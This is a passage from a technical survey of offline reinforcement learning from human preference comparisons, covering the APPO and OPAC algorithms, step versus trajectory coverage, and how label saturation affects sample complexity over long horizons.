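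|[return difference under r] − [return difference under r̂]|.

Suppose half the recorded trajectories are LL and half are RR. Let the estimate be (a, b) = (0.6, −0.2), with a and b between −1 and 1, and let λ = 3. The estimate gives LL an advantage of 0.2 over the behaviour policy. Lowering a + b by x would reduce this advantage by x/2, but it would add 3x/2 to the penalty because a random pair contrasts LL with RR half the time. The second player therefore does better to keep r̂ unchanged, and LL's advantage stays at 0.2.

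LR has an estimated advantage of 0.4. Here the second player can set a = −0.6 and b = 1, which leaves a + b unchanged and incurs no penalty. LR's advantage falls to −0.8, and the first player chooses LL.

More generally, if no trajectory is more than λ times as likely under a policy as in the data, no change of reward can lower that policy's rating, so the policy receives no penalty. The theorem therefore sets λ slightly above the trajectory coverage of the best policy. In practice nobody knows this coverage, so users have to tune λ.

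Kang and Oh do not use the log-likelihood for the penalty because it gives no statistical guarantee without a carefully chosen multiplier. The log-likelihood is nearly flat near the MLE, so it barely penalizes small deviations, whereas the absolute value in D penalizes them in proportion to their size.

The game still seems to require running π, since J(π; r) depends on the states that π visits. APPO avoids this with an identity called the performance difference lemma. Let Q_h(s, a) be the action-value function, the expected return from step h onwards after taking action a in state s and then following π. Let Q_h(s, π) be its average over the actions that π would choose. Then

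J(π; r) − J(μ; r) = sum over h of the average of [Q_h(s_h, π) − Q_h(s_h, a_h)] over recorded trajectories.

All the states on the right come from the data. Suppose the behaviour policy gripped the handle in half the recordings and the rim in the other half. Gripping the handle has a value of 0.92 and gripping the rim 0.52, so the average is 0.72. Always gripping the handle therefore has an average advantage of 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 at step 1. This is exactly the difference in expected return between the two policies, and we can calculate it without running the new policy.

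The second player therefore chooses an action-value function f instead of a reward. Any f implies a reward, namely the value now minus the expected value at the next step:

r_h(s, a) = f_h(s, a) − E[f_{h+1}(s′, π)].

APPO then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit r̂ to the labels and a transition model P̂ to the unlabelled trajectories.
2. Start with a policy π₁ that chooses all actions with equal probability.
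3. In round t, find the f_t that minimizes the estimated advantage of π_t over the behaviour policy plus λ times the deviation of the implied reward from r̂. P̂ supplies the expectation over s′.
4. Set π_{t+1}(a | s) proportional to π_t(a | s) · exp(η f_t(s, a)), where η is a step size.
5. After T rounds, return a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random for each episode.

The guarantee requires the reward and transition classes to contain the truth, and the class of functions f to contain the action-value function of every policy under every candidate reward. The trajectory coverage C_tr of the best policy must also be finite. Then, up to constants, the sub-optimality is at most

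C_tr · κ · √(H log(|ℛ|/δ)/n) + R_max · H · √(max{HT log(H|ℱ|/δ), log(H|𝒫|/δ)}/m) + R_max · H · √(log|A|/T),

where |ℛ|, |ℱ|, |𝒫| and |A| are the numbers of candidate rewards, value functions, transition models and actions. (Infinite classes need covering numbers instead.)

More rounds shrink the last term but enlarge the middle one. Each policy depends on all the functions chosen in earlier rounds, so more rounds mean more possible policies, and the data must be accurate for all of them. To come within ε of the best policy, the number of rounds T must grow like 1/ε² and the number of unlabelled pairs m like 1/ε⁴. Halving the error takes 16 times as many unlabelled pairs, whereas FREEHAND-transition needs four times as many trajectories to learn the dynamics. For H = R_max = 10 and ε = 1, APPO needs about 10⁹ unlabelled pairs and FREEHAND-transition about 10⁴ trajectories, before constants,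 logarithms and coverage. The number of labels APPO needs matches FREEHAND's. APPO can be a good choice if a robot has produced many recordings and people have labelled few of them, but a billion recordings is a lot for any robot to produce. The bound may be much too pessimistic.

Kang and Oh call APPO computationally efficient. It replaces the nested problem with steps that standard deep-learning software can attempt, but choosing f_t is generally still a non-convex problem, and the theorem assumes that the program solves it.

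### OPAC: three losses

OPAC, which Ren and Xie introduced in June 2026, doesn't need a transition model. The original version learns from one numerical score per trajectory, and a second version learns from preferences. In the preference version, both trajectories of a pair come from the same behaviour policy, which chooses actions based only on the current state and step. In each round, OPAC chooses a value function f and a step reward r together to minimize

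(advantage loss) + β · (Bellman loss) + β · (preference loss).

The advantage loss is the average over the recorded trajectories of

sum over h of [f_h(s_h, π) − f_h(s_h, a_h)],

as in APPO. Minimizing it makes the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the behaviour policy, and this is where the pessimism comes from. It also does the work of FREEHAND's reference distribution, because adding a constant to f_h doesn't change the loss.

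The Bellman loss ties f to r. The value of an action should equal its reward plus the value of the next state, so the target is y_h = r_h(s_h, a_h) + f_{h+1}(s_{h+1}, π). The loss is

sum over h of {average of (f_h − y_h)² − lowest average of (g − y_h)² over all g in the class}.

The subtraction removes the error caused by random transitions. Suppose an action earns no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The correct value is 0.5, but its squared error is 0.25 in every recording. With enough data, the best g has the same error, so the difference is 0. A wrong value of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.29, so its loss is 0.04. Without the subtraction, the algorithm would favour functions f that make all possible next states look equally valuable, because their targets vary less.

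The preference loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under r. It is the only part of the objective that uses the labels.

After choosing f_k in round k, OPAC updates the policy with exponential weights, just as APPO does:

π_{k+1}(a | s) is proportional to π_k(a | s) · exp(f_k(s, a)/η).

In OPAC, a larger η means smaller steps. Suppose there are two actions, L and R, η = 10, and f_k is one point higher for L than for R in every round. The probability of L then rises from 50% to 73% after ten updates and to 99.3% after fifty.

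The small steps limit how much the policy loses as the value functions change. If all values lie between 0 and H and η is chosen well, then for any sequence of functions f_k, the policies fall short of any fixed policy by at most H²√(log|A|/(2K)) on average over K rounds, as measured by the f_k. Because this bound applies to the average over rounds, OPAC returns a mixture that draws one of the K policies for each episode. With ten steps and four actions, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 10.

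The guarantee requires three assumptions about the reward and value classes. The reward class must contain the true reward. Approximate realizability requires the value class to contain, for every policy, a function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation under the true reward. Completeness requires that, for every policy, every candidate reward r and every f in the value class, the class also nearly contains the function obtained by adding r to the expected value of f at the next step. A larger value class makes realizability easier to satisfy but can break completeness, because each added function produces new functions that the class must also nearly contain. Completeness is hard to check when the value class is a neural network.

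Under these assumptions, the sub-optimality shrinks at a rate of 1/√n when K is at least n. The bound depends on step coverage rather than trajectory coverage, and on two constants that describe the preference curve over the range of possible returns. OPAC needs no unlabelled data because it computes the advantage and Bellman losses from the 2n trajectories in the labelled pairs.

| | FREEHAND-transition | APPO | Preference-based OPAC |
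|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the reward | Any function of the trajectory | Sum over steps | Sum over steps |
| Transition model | Yes, with a confidence set | Yes, a single estimate | No |
| Conditions on the classes | Contain the true reward and transitions | Contain the true reward and transitions, and all action-value functions | Contain the true reward; approximate realizability and completeness for values |
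| Coverage in the bound | C for rewards, C_P for transitions | Trajectory coverage | Step coverage |
| Main computation | Nested worst-case search over policies, rewards and transitions | T rounds of choosing f and updating the policy | K rounds of choosing f and r and updating the policy |
| Unlabelled data | None beyond the labelled pairs | Separate set, growing like 1/ε⁴ | None beyond the labelled pairs |

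Of the three, OPAC places the weakest requirements on the data but the strongest on the value class. APPO avoids assuming completeness by learning the transitions, which may be difficult when the states are camera images. If people's judgments depend on something that no sum of step rewards can express, only FREEHAND of the three has a theorem that applies.

### Linear constraints without a preference model

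All three algorithms assume a known function that maps return differences to choice probabilities. Kim and colleagues drop this assumption in their linear-programming approach, which applies to discounted problems with finitely many states and actions.

For each trajectory, let ψ(s, a) be the number of visits to a state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The return is then rᵀψ, which is linear in the table of rewards r. Each comparison becomes one linear constraint,

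rᵀ(ψ_loser − ψ_winner) ≤ ε_r,

so the losing trajectory may have a higher return than the winner by at most the slack ε_r. The algorithm keeps every r with entries between −1 and 1 that satisfies all the constraints. This set is a polyhedron, and a linear programme can search it efficiently.

The constraints use only the winner of each comparison, so a misspecified preference curve can't bias them. But they don't depend on how often each side wins. If LL beats RR in 62 of 100 comparisons, the 62 wins require a + b ≥ −ε_r and the 38 losses require a + b ≤ ε_r. The constraints would be the same if LL had won 99 times. In both cases the set is symmetric around zero and gives no reason to prefer LL, whereas the MLE of a + b is 0.49 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

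Kim and colleagues introduce the slack because contradictory labels would otherwise leave either no solution or only useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere. They suggest starting with a large slack and lowering it until the set of solutions becomes trivial or empty. The zero reward satisfies the constraints for any nonnegative slack, so the user also needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

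Their guarantee for comparisons concerns new pairs, not policies. Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a new pair from the same source violates the constraint with probability at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 3.9% for n = 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05. This bound holds for a reward chosen before seeing the data. As printed, the theorem is stated for every reward in the set, which can't be right because the bound doesn't depend on the number of states. With a billion states and a thousand comparisons, a reward could fit all the recorded pairs and be wrong almost everywhere else.

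A guarantee about policies requires demonstrations by an expert. The conditions for given occupancies to be optimal are linear in the reward and an auxiliary value function, so the rewards under which the expert's behaviour is nearly optimal also form a polyhedron. The algorithm can intersect this set with the one from the comparisons. Under any reward in the intersection, the expert is nearly as good as every policy whose occupancies are at most B times the expert's, where the user chooses B. The comparisons help to rule out uninformative rewards.

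Kim and colleagues tested the comparison method on random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, with 200 runs for each sample size. Its error fell faster than the error of Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic MLE. But the simulated judge always picked the trajectory with the higher return. This contradicts the BTL model and produces no conflicting labels, so the test favoured the linear constraints. The test did not measure how well the constraints work with people who sometimes make mistakes.

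## Must the data cover whole trajectories or only their steps?

APPO's guarantee depends on trajectory coverage, while OPAC's depends only on step coverage. For a long task, step coverage can take a few thousand recordings when trajectory coverage would take more than anyone could collect. The two guarantees belong to lines of work that make different assumptions about how the recorded actions were chosen. Under one set of assumptions, Zhan and colleagues proved in 2023 that step coverage is not enough for learning from trajectory comparisons, no matter how many there are. Under another, Ren and Xie gave a guarantee in 2026 that needs only step coverage.

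### Two ways to measure coverage

Let π be the target policy, usually the best one, and let μ be the distribution of the recorded trajectories. Write d_h^π(s, a) for the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h(s, a) for the same probability in the data. Step coverage is

C_st = largest value of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a) over all h, s and a.

Trajectory coverage applies the same idea to complete trajectories:

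C_tr = largest value of d^π(τ) / μ(τ) over all τ,

where d^π(τ) is the probability that π produces τ. Small values are good, and 1 is the best possible. A step coverage of 5 means that everything the target policy does at any step occurs at least a fifth as often in the data. Either ratio is infinite if the target policy does something that never occurs in the data.

C_st is never larger than C_tr. The probability of a step is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that contain it, so if every trajectory is at most C times as likely under π as in the data, then every step is too.

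In the other direction, the gap can be enormous. If the behaviour policy chooses actions based only on the current state, the transition probabilities in d^π(τ) and μ(τ) cancel, which leaves

d^π(τ) / μ(τ) = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / μ(a_H | s_H)].

This is a product of H factors. Suppose there is one state at each of 20 steps, and the behaviour policy takes the target's action half the time. Step coverage is then 2, but trajectory coverage is 2²⁰, about a million. Recordings of a nearly perfect operator have the same problem on longer tasks. If the operator takes the target's action 90% of the time, step coverage is 1.11, while trajectory coverage is about 8 for 20 steps and 37,600 for 100 steps.

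Proposition 2 of Zhan and colleagues states that for every C ≥ 1 and every horizon H there is a problem with C_st = C and C_tr = C^H. The paper's proof uses a dataset in which the target's trajectory never occurs, so C_tr is infinite rather than C^H. The proposition still holds, because the example above proves it when the behaviour policy takes the target's action with probability 1/C at each step. The difference between these two datasets explains the apparent contradiction.

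### Good step coverage with useless labels

In the two-step example, a and b are the advantages of L over R at steps 1 and 2. Suppose half the recorded trajectories are LL and half are RR. Each action occurs in half of them at each step, so step coverage is at most 2 for every policy. LR and RL never occur, so their trajectory coverage is infinite.

The true (a, b) could be (1, −1) or (−1, 1). In both cases a + b = 0, so LL and RR have the same return and every label is a coin flip. The table shows how far each trajectory's return falls below the best one.

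| Trajectory | Loss if (a, b) = (1, −1) | Loss if (a, b) = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| LR | 0 | 2 |
| RL | 2 | 0 |
| LL | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 1 | 1 |

A learner can't tell the two cases apart even with a billion comparisons, so it has to behave the same way in both. The two losses add up to 2 in every row, so they also add up to 2 for any policy that randomizes. Every learner therefore loses at least 1, out of a possible 2, in one of the cases.

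The same recordings would be enough if the learner saw the reward at each step. The LL recordings would show what L earns at step 1 and the RR recordings what R earns at step 2, so the learner could add the two to find what LR earns. A score for each complete trajectory would not help, because LL and RR would always get the same score. The difficulty therefore comes from feedback on whole trajectories, of which comparisons are only one form.

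Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues generalizes this example. For every C > 1 and every H ≥ 2, there are problems with step coverage at most C on which any algorithm's expected sub-optimality is at least a constant times min{C − 1, 1}. The reward in these problems is an ordinary sum over steps. The bound does not depend on the number of comparisons, so more data does not lower it.

For C ≥ 2, the proof uses one state and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Only the last two steps can earn reward, and every recorded trajectory takes a₂ at exactly one of them. In one version of the problem, a₁ earns 1 at each of these steps and a₂ earns 0. The other version swaps these rewards. Every recorded trajectory earns 1 in both versions, while the best policy earns 2. With C = 2, this is the LL–RR dataset with the action names swapped at the last step.

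For C between 1 and 2, the proof adds a second start state in which the data already show an optimal policy. The hard choice comes up in only a fraction C − 1 of episodes, so the loss shrinks in proportion. At C = 1 there is no loss. The data match the target policy at every step, so the learner can copy the recorded actions if that policy is deterministic.

Theorem 3 gives a lower bound for trajectory coverage. If C_tr is at most C, some problem still forces every algorithm to lose at least a constant times

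min{C − 1, √((C − 1)/n)}.

In the hard case for C ≥ 2, a fraction 1/C of the recorded trajectories take a₁ at every step, and the rest take a₂ at every step. The all-a₁ trajectory is worth either 1/2 + x or 1/2 − x, and every other trajectory is worth 1/2. Only pairs that compare the all-a₁ trajectory with the all-a₂ trajectory are informative, and these are at most a fraction 2/C of all pairs. If x is about √(C/n), there are too few such pairs to determine whether the all-a₁ trajectory is better or worse than the rest. FREEHAND's upper bound grows like √(C_tr/n) in the worst case, so for large n the upper and lower bounds nearly match in C and n.

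Zhan and colleagues conclude that step coverage cannot replace trajectory coverage without further assumptions, for example about the structure of the reward. They describe this as the first theoretical result to show that feedback on trajectories is intrinsically harder to learn from offline than feedback on steps. Kang and Oh, who developed APPO, take it to mean that learning from preferences is strictly harder than standard offline reinforcement learning.

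Theorem 3 supports this conclusion less than it seems to. In its hard case, a₁ occurs at each step in a fraction 1/C of the recordings, so step coverage is also C. The theorem proves that poor coverage makes learning harder, but this example can't show which of the two ratios determines how much harder. The example's reward is also not a sum over steps when H is 2 or more, because taking a₂ even once loses the whole bonus. For rewards that are sums over steps, the argument against step coverage therefore depends on Theorem 2.

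### Why the steps can be enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that, in offline learning, feedback on whole trajectories is statistically no harder to use than feedback on steps, apart from factors polynomial in H. Their question matters in practice because some developers pay people to check every step of a language model's reasoning, not just its final answer.

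Their main tool is the change of trajectory measure lemma. Let f(s, a) be any function of a state and an action, and let f(τ) be its sum along a trajectory. For two policies π and μ that choose actions based only on the current state,

E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ c · H³ · C_st · E_μ[f(τ)²],

where E_π and E_μ are averages over the trajectories of each policy and c is a constant. To apply the lemma, let f be the error of the estimated reward at each step. The average on the right is then the squared error in the returns of recorded trajectories, which the labels keep small. The average on the left is the squared error on the target policy's trajectories, which determines how good the learned policy will be.

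Multiplying by C_tr is the obvious way to get from one average to the other. With C_st = 2 and an independent choice at each of 20 steps, C_tr is about a million, while H³ · C_st is 16,000. With 50 steps, they are about 10¹⁵ and 250,000.

At first sight, the lemma should be false. An estimate could be 1 too high at one step and 1 too low at another, so that it gives the right return for every recorded trajectory and the wrong return for a new one. This is exactly what happens with LL and RR. The proof shows that errors can't keep cancelling in this way if the behaviour policy looks only at the current state:

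1. Take the recorded trajectories that pass through a state s, and split the error of each into the sum before s and the sum from s onwards. Given s, these two parts are independent, because neither the environment nor the behaviour policy remembers how the robot got there. The variance of a sum of independent parts is the sum of their variances. If the total is nearly always close to zero, each part must therefore be nearly constant: about c(s) before s and about −c(s) afterwards.
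2. Now take a transition from s to s′ through action a. The error is about c(s) before the transition and about −c(s′) after it, and the total is close to zero. It follows that f(s, a) ≈ c(s′) − c(s).
3. Add up these errors along any trajectory made of such transitions. The intermediate values cancel, so the total error is again close to zero. If the recorded totals are within η of zero, the new total is at most 5Hη. This also holds for trajectories that nobody recorded.
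4. Some transitions do not fit the pattern, but they are rare in the data. The target policy makes each transition at most C_st times as often as the data contain it. Over H steps, the chance that its trajectory includes a misfit is therefore at most H · C_st times a small probability.

Coverage enters only in the last step of the proof, where it applies to one transition at a time. This is why the product of H ratios never arises. Putting the pieces together gives

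P_π(|f(τ)| ≥ η) ≤ 33 · H · C_st · P_μ(|f(τ)| ≥ η/(15H)).

The factor H³ in the lemma is the product of the H in front of C_st and the square of the H inside the second probability. The argument holds only if the behaviour policy is memoryless, but the target policy could have memory, since the argument uses only the frequency of its transitions.

The formula f(s, a) ≈ c(s′) − c(s) describes potential shaping, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. The lemma therefore implies that if an estimate predicts the recorded returns well, any large errors it makes on individual steps either don't change this ranking or occur on transitions that are rare in the data.

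The constant c in the published proof is 33 · 15² = 7,425, which is probably far larger than necessary. With C_st = 2, the lemma gives a smaller factor than 2^H only for trajectories of at least 29 steps. In the example with 20 independent choices between L and R, a direct calculation shows that the squared error on the all-L trajectory is at most 21 times the average squared error on the recordings.

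### From the lemma to guarantees for comparisons

Jia and colleagues first apply the lemma to numerical scores. A user can fit a step reward to the scores of half the trajectories, label the other half with the estimated rewards, and run any standard offline algorithm on the labeled data. The additional error grows only with the square root of step coverage.

Comparisons reveal only differences in return, but this is not a serious obstacle. If both trajectories in a pair come independently from the same policy, the mean squared error of the estimated return difference is exactly twice the variance of f(τ), the error in the estimated return of a single trajectory. The labels therefore limit how far f(τ) strays from its average. That average shifts every policy's estimated value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

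Theorem 4 in the paper bounds the error from using the maximum likelihood reward to compare the returns of any two policies. The bound is proportional to √(C/n), where C is the larger of the two policies' step coverages, with further factors for the horizon and the range of returns. If the user picks the policy with the highest estimated return, the guarantee requires the data to cover both π⋆ and the learned policy π̂, which nobody knows in advance. Greedy policies had the same weakness in the bandit setting. For numerical scores, Jia and colleagues remove the requirement on π̂ by adding pessimism.

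Ren and Xie do this for comparisons. Their Theorem 3 states that the preference version of OPAC falls short of the best policy by an amount of order

H² · √(C_st/n),

up to logarithms and constants that depend on the preference curve. Here C_st is the step coverage of the best policy alone. Here too, a single memoryless policy produces all the recordings.

The lemma also applies to the coverage factor C in Zhan and colleagues' FREEHAND bound. Suppose the candidate class contains only sums over steps, and both trajectories in a pair are drawn independently from the same memoryless policy, which is also the reference. Then C is at most a constant times √(H³ · C_st), so FREEHAND also needs only step coverage. In the example with 20 independent choices, C for the all-L policy is at most √10, about 3.2, while √C_tr is 1,024. The upper bound in the 2023 paper is therefore better than its discussion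 of trajectory coverage suggests.

### The behaviour policy's memory

Unlike the positive results, Theorem 2 allows the two trajectories of a pair to come from different distributions and recorded actions to depend on more than the current state. These differences could explain the conflict.

In the theorem's proof, both trajectories come from the same distribution, so the impossibility does not require different distributions. The theorem's wording suggests otherwise, because it begins by asserting that some distribution μ₁ for the second trajectory makes learning impossible. An unhelpful second source would not prevent learning anyway. If the two trajectories are independent, the mean squared error of the return difference is at least the variance of f(τ) under the first source, so errors on the first source still show up in the labels.

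The proof relies on a dataset in which the last action depends on the previous one. The last action is a₁ if the previous one was a₂, and a₂ if the previous one was a₁. There is only one state, so a policy that depends only on the state could not produce this pattern. The LL–RR dataset also requires memory of the previous action, because its second action always repeats the first.

This invalidates the first step of the lemma's proof. Suppose the truth is (1, −1) and the estimate is (−1, 1). The error at step 1 is +1 for L and −1 for R, and at step 2 it is −1 for L and +1 for R. The errors cancel only because the second action depends on the first. If the second choice were independent of the first, the errors would add up to 2 or −2 in half the recordings and would be detectable from the labels.

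The next table compares three behaviour policies, all of which choose L half the time at each step. The last column gives the average of (x₁ − x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the feature difference for a random pair. This average measures how informative the pairs are about a − b.

| Second action | Step coverage of LR | Trajectory coverage of LR | Information about a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
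| Always repeats the first | 2 | infinite | 0 |
| Repeats the first 99% of the time | 2 | 200 | 0.02 |
| Independent of the first | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Step coverage is 2 in every row, but estimating a − b equally well takes 50 times as many comparisons from the middle dataset as from the last one. No number of comparisons from the first dataset is enough.

With independent choices, one random pair in eight compares LR with RL. A person picks LR in 88% of these comparisons if (a, b) = (1, −1) and in 12% if (a, b) = (−1, 1). Half of the pairs differ at only one step, and these also help, because the person picks the trajectory with the better action 73% of the time. A hundred comparisons would almost certainly be enough to tell the two cases apart.

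The choices do not have to be evenly balanced. If the behaviour policy chooses L with probability p at step 1 and q at step 2, the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[2p(1 − p), 0], [0, 2q(1 − q)]].

The off-diagonal entries are zero because the two choices are independent. If the policy sometimes takes each action at each step, both diagonal entries are positive, and the labels determine a and b separately.

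Any behaviour policy becomes memoryless if the state contains enough information. If the state at step 2 records the first action, for example, the policy behind the LL–RR dataset depends only on the state, and the lemma applies. But the action R then never occurs in the state "after L", so the step coverage of LR is infinite. For the policy that repeats its first action 99% of the time, the step coverage of LR rises from 2 to 200. The dataset in Theorem 2 has good step coverage only because its state leaves out something that influenced the recorded actions. Step coverage is a reliable guide when the state includes all such influences.

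How the recordings are paired also matters. Suppose all four trajectories are equally common, but LL is compared only with RR, and LR and RL only with other recordings of the same actions. The labels again contain no information about a − b, even though the behaviour policy had no memory. Jia and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two trajectories in a pair are independent. If the pairs are chosen by some other rule, Σ should be checked directly, because neither coverage ratio accounts for the pairing.

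### Which datasets meet the conditions?

Recordings from a single memoryless policy that sometimes tries different actions meet the condition on memory. Recordings from several versions of the robot's software may not, even if each version is memoryless. For example, if one version always chooses L and another always chooses R, they produce the LL–RR dataset. The mixture is harmless when one version covers the target policy's steps by itself and supplies a reasonable share of the data. If that version produced a third of the recordings, both trajectories come from it in a ninth of random pairs, and the lemma applies to those pairs.

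Human operators are more difficult because they plan ahead. Suppose an operator grips the cup firmly when they intend to lift it smoothly, and only then. If the camera image shows the grip's firmness, a firm grip followed by a jerky lift has no step coverage, and the ratio correctly indicates the gap. If the image does not show it, step coverage can look fine even though the labels can't separate the value of the grip from the value of the lift. A user could check for this problem before collecting labels by testing whether earlier actions help predict the next action given the current state. If they do, the behaviour policy depends on history that the state does not capture.

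The positive results also require the return to be a sum over steps. Ren and Xie show that if a trajectory instead counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and a step coverage that does not grow with H. Suppose each of 20 steps has one right and one wrong action, and the recorded actions were chosen at random. Only about one recording in a million succeeds, so nearly every comparison is between two failures with the same return. For a reward like this, the data have to contain whole successful trajectories, so Zhan and colleagues were right to mention the structure of the reward as an assumption that could matter.

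Language models satisfy the condition on memory automatically, because the state is the entire text so far. But as Jia and colleagues point out, the last state then already contains the rest of the trajectory, so step coverage is essentially the same as trajectory coverage. If each token of a 100-token answer is 1.1 times as likely under the target policy as in the data, both ratios are about 13,800. Step coverage is an advantage only when different histories can lead to the same state, as they often do in robotics.

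Their new guarantee for direct preference optimization has the same restriction. For deterministic transitions, their bound replaces trajectory coverage with the worst step coverage of any policy in the class. The theorem still assumes a limit on the logarithm of the trajectory ratio for every policy in the class, so trajectory coverage must be finite, although it can be exponentially large without making the bound worse. For language models, restricting the class of rewards is more promising than relying on either ratio, because the factor C in FREEHAND's bound can be small even when both ratios are huge.

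## How many comparisons are needed as the horizon grows?

Good step coverage removes one source of exponential growth from the guarantees, but a longer horizon still makes comparisons less useful for two reasons. The first is saturation. When two returns are far apart, people almost always pick the better trajectory, so the labels provide little information about the size of the gap. The second is that even when the returns are close, each label has to provide information about H rewards at once.

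### When the answer is almost certain

If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the returns of two trajectories can differ by up to H. The slope constant κ is the reciprocal of the preference curve's smallest slope, so it equals 2 + exp(H) + exp(−H). In the bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues, the number of comparisons required is proportional to κ². The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate a gap of the stated size with a standard error of 0.5.

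| Gap in return | Slope of the curve | κ² | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 26 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 22,600 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 485 million | 88,000 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 billion |

With a gap of 10, people pick the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons. These rare mistakes are the only evidence of how large the gap is, and 88,000 comparisons contain about four of them.

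This doesn't matter if the only decision is between those two trajectories, but it can matter for other decisions. Suppose trajectories A, B and C have returns of 10, 9 and 0, and the dataset compares A with C 1,000 times and B with C 1,000 times. There is an 84% chance that nobody ever picks C. In that case, the labels for A and B are identical, so any learner can only guess which is better. If A and B were compared directly twenty times, a majority would favor A about 98% of the time.

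The example also shows that the flat parts of the curve make offline learning harder, which the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues left open. The feature differences in this dataset cover both A and B well, yet the number of labels needed to rank them grows exponentially with their lead over C.

The square in κ², by contrast, comes from the proof by Zhu and colleagues, which allows for every label being as noisy as one from an even contest. But under the BTL model, the variance of a label equals the slope of the curve, so nearly certain answers have almost no noise. For large datasets, the number of comparisons needed therefore grows like κ rather than κ², which is why the last column of the table grows more slowly than the one before it.

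This saving depends on people making mistakes exactly as the model predicts. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, 88,000 comparisons contain about 4,400 random votes for the worse trajectory, which the learner can't distinguish from the four informative ones. Estimating a gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.5 would then take about 114 million comparisons, even if the learner knew the share of random answers.

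### The range of returns matters, not the number of steps

Saturation depends on how far apart the returns can be. If a robot's return is 1 when the cup ends up on the shelf and 0 otherwise, the largest gap is 1 and κ is about 5, whether the task takes 10 steps or 1,000. Comparing shorter segments also limits the gap. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the standard practical set-up, in which people compare segments of a fixed length k. If step rewards are between 0 and 1, the returns of two segments differ by at most k, however long the full episode is.

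The number of comparisons needed also depends on how sensitive people are to differences in return. Ren and Xie write the probability of picking τ over τ′ as σ(γ(R(τ) − R(τ′))), where γ measures this sensitivity. The formulas so far used γ = 1. If people respond to the average reward per step instead of the sum, then γ = 1/H and the scaled difference in return never exceeds 1. This removes saturation, but it also makes one good action harder to detect in a long trajectory, because that action changes the log-odds of winning by only 1/H.

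The figures for κ are also worst cases over trajectories. Suppose each of 20 steps offers one action worth 1 and another worth 0, and the behaviour policy chooses between them at random. The total rewards of two trajectories could differ by 20, but 57% of random pairs differ by at most 2. The average slope is about 0.11, which is 50 million times the smallest slope. For such data, the average slope falls only like 1/√H as episodes get longer, because a fair share of pairs still have similar total rewards. A dataset that always pairs an expert's trajectory with a beginner's would come much closer to the worst case.

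### Can an algorithm avoid the exponential factor?

An algorithm that chooses what to compare can avoid this exponential scaling. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that generates two responses to a prompt and receives a label indicating which is preferred. Many earlier methods take the second response from a weak policy, such as the model before training. The current policy then wins nearly every comparison, even with mediocre responses, so the labels provide little information about how to improve it.

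Their algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps replacing the opponent. It trains a policy to beat a fixed opponent, makes the trained policy the next opponent, and repeats this about R_max times, where R_max is the range of rewards. Even against a weak opponent, each round of training gains a roughly constant amount of reward. After enough rounds the opponent is close to the best policy, the contests are close, and a small change in reward has a clear effect on the win rate. To come within ε of the best policy, SE-POPO needs a number of comparisons of order

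d · R_max⁷ · log|ℛ| / ε²,

where |ℛ| is again the number of candidate rewards. The growth is polynomial, but the seventh power is large. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is smaller than exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 22. The main theorem also assumes that the probability of winning is linear in known features, although an appendix extends it to more general models.

The experiments provide some support for the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using another model as the judge. After two rounds, the trained model beat the original in 87% of comparisons, whether the second response during training came from the current model or the original. The average reward was higher when it came from the current model (−3.35 versus −4.09). For the third round, the paper's table and text disagree about which version had the higher reward, so this evidence is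 weak.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues also avoid an unfavourable dependence on κ, and their result covers general classes of reward functions. But both papers study single-step problems in which the learner collects new comparisons, and Chen and colleagues list sequential problems as future work. There seems to be no comparable result for fixed datasets. The example with A, B and C shows that such a result would need an extra condition, since no algorithm can rank A and B from a few one-sided contests. One natural condition is that the dataset contains enough close contests between good trajectories. If the trajectories have been recorded but not yet labelled, whoever collects the labels can meet this condition by pairing trajectories of similar quality.

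### One number for a whole trajectory

To study the cost of summing separately from saturation, Ren and Xie first replace comparisons with numerical labels. Each recorded trajectory has one label between 0 and H, and the average label for a given trajectory equals its return. Theorem 1 states that OPAC, their pessimistic algorithm, comes within ε of the best policy with a number of trajectories of order

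H⁴ · C_st / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where C_st is the step coverage of the best policy. This assumes that the reward and value classes satisfy the conditions of the method exactly. Theorem 2 states that, for large H, some problems with a step coverage of at most 2 require order H⁴/ε² trajectories from any algorithm. For learning with a reward at every step, they cite a lower bound of order H³/ε² by Xie and co-authors (2021), and conclude that replacing H rewards with one label costs an extra factor of H.

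The hard problem has one state per step and two actions. At each step, one action gives a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other gives (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner does not know which is which. The behaviour policy chooses actions at random. A trajectory with return R gets the label H with probability R/H and the label 0 otherwise.

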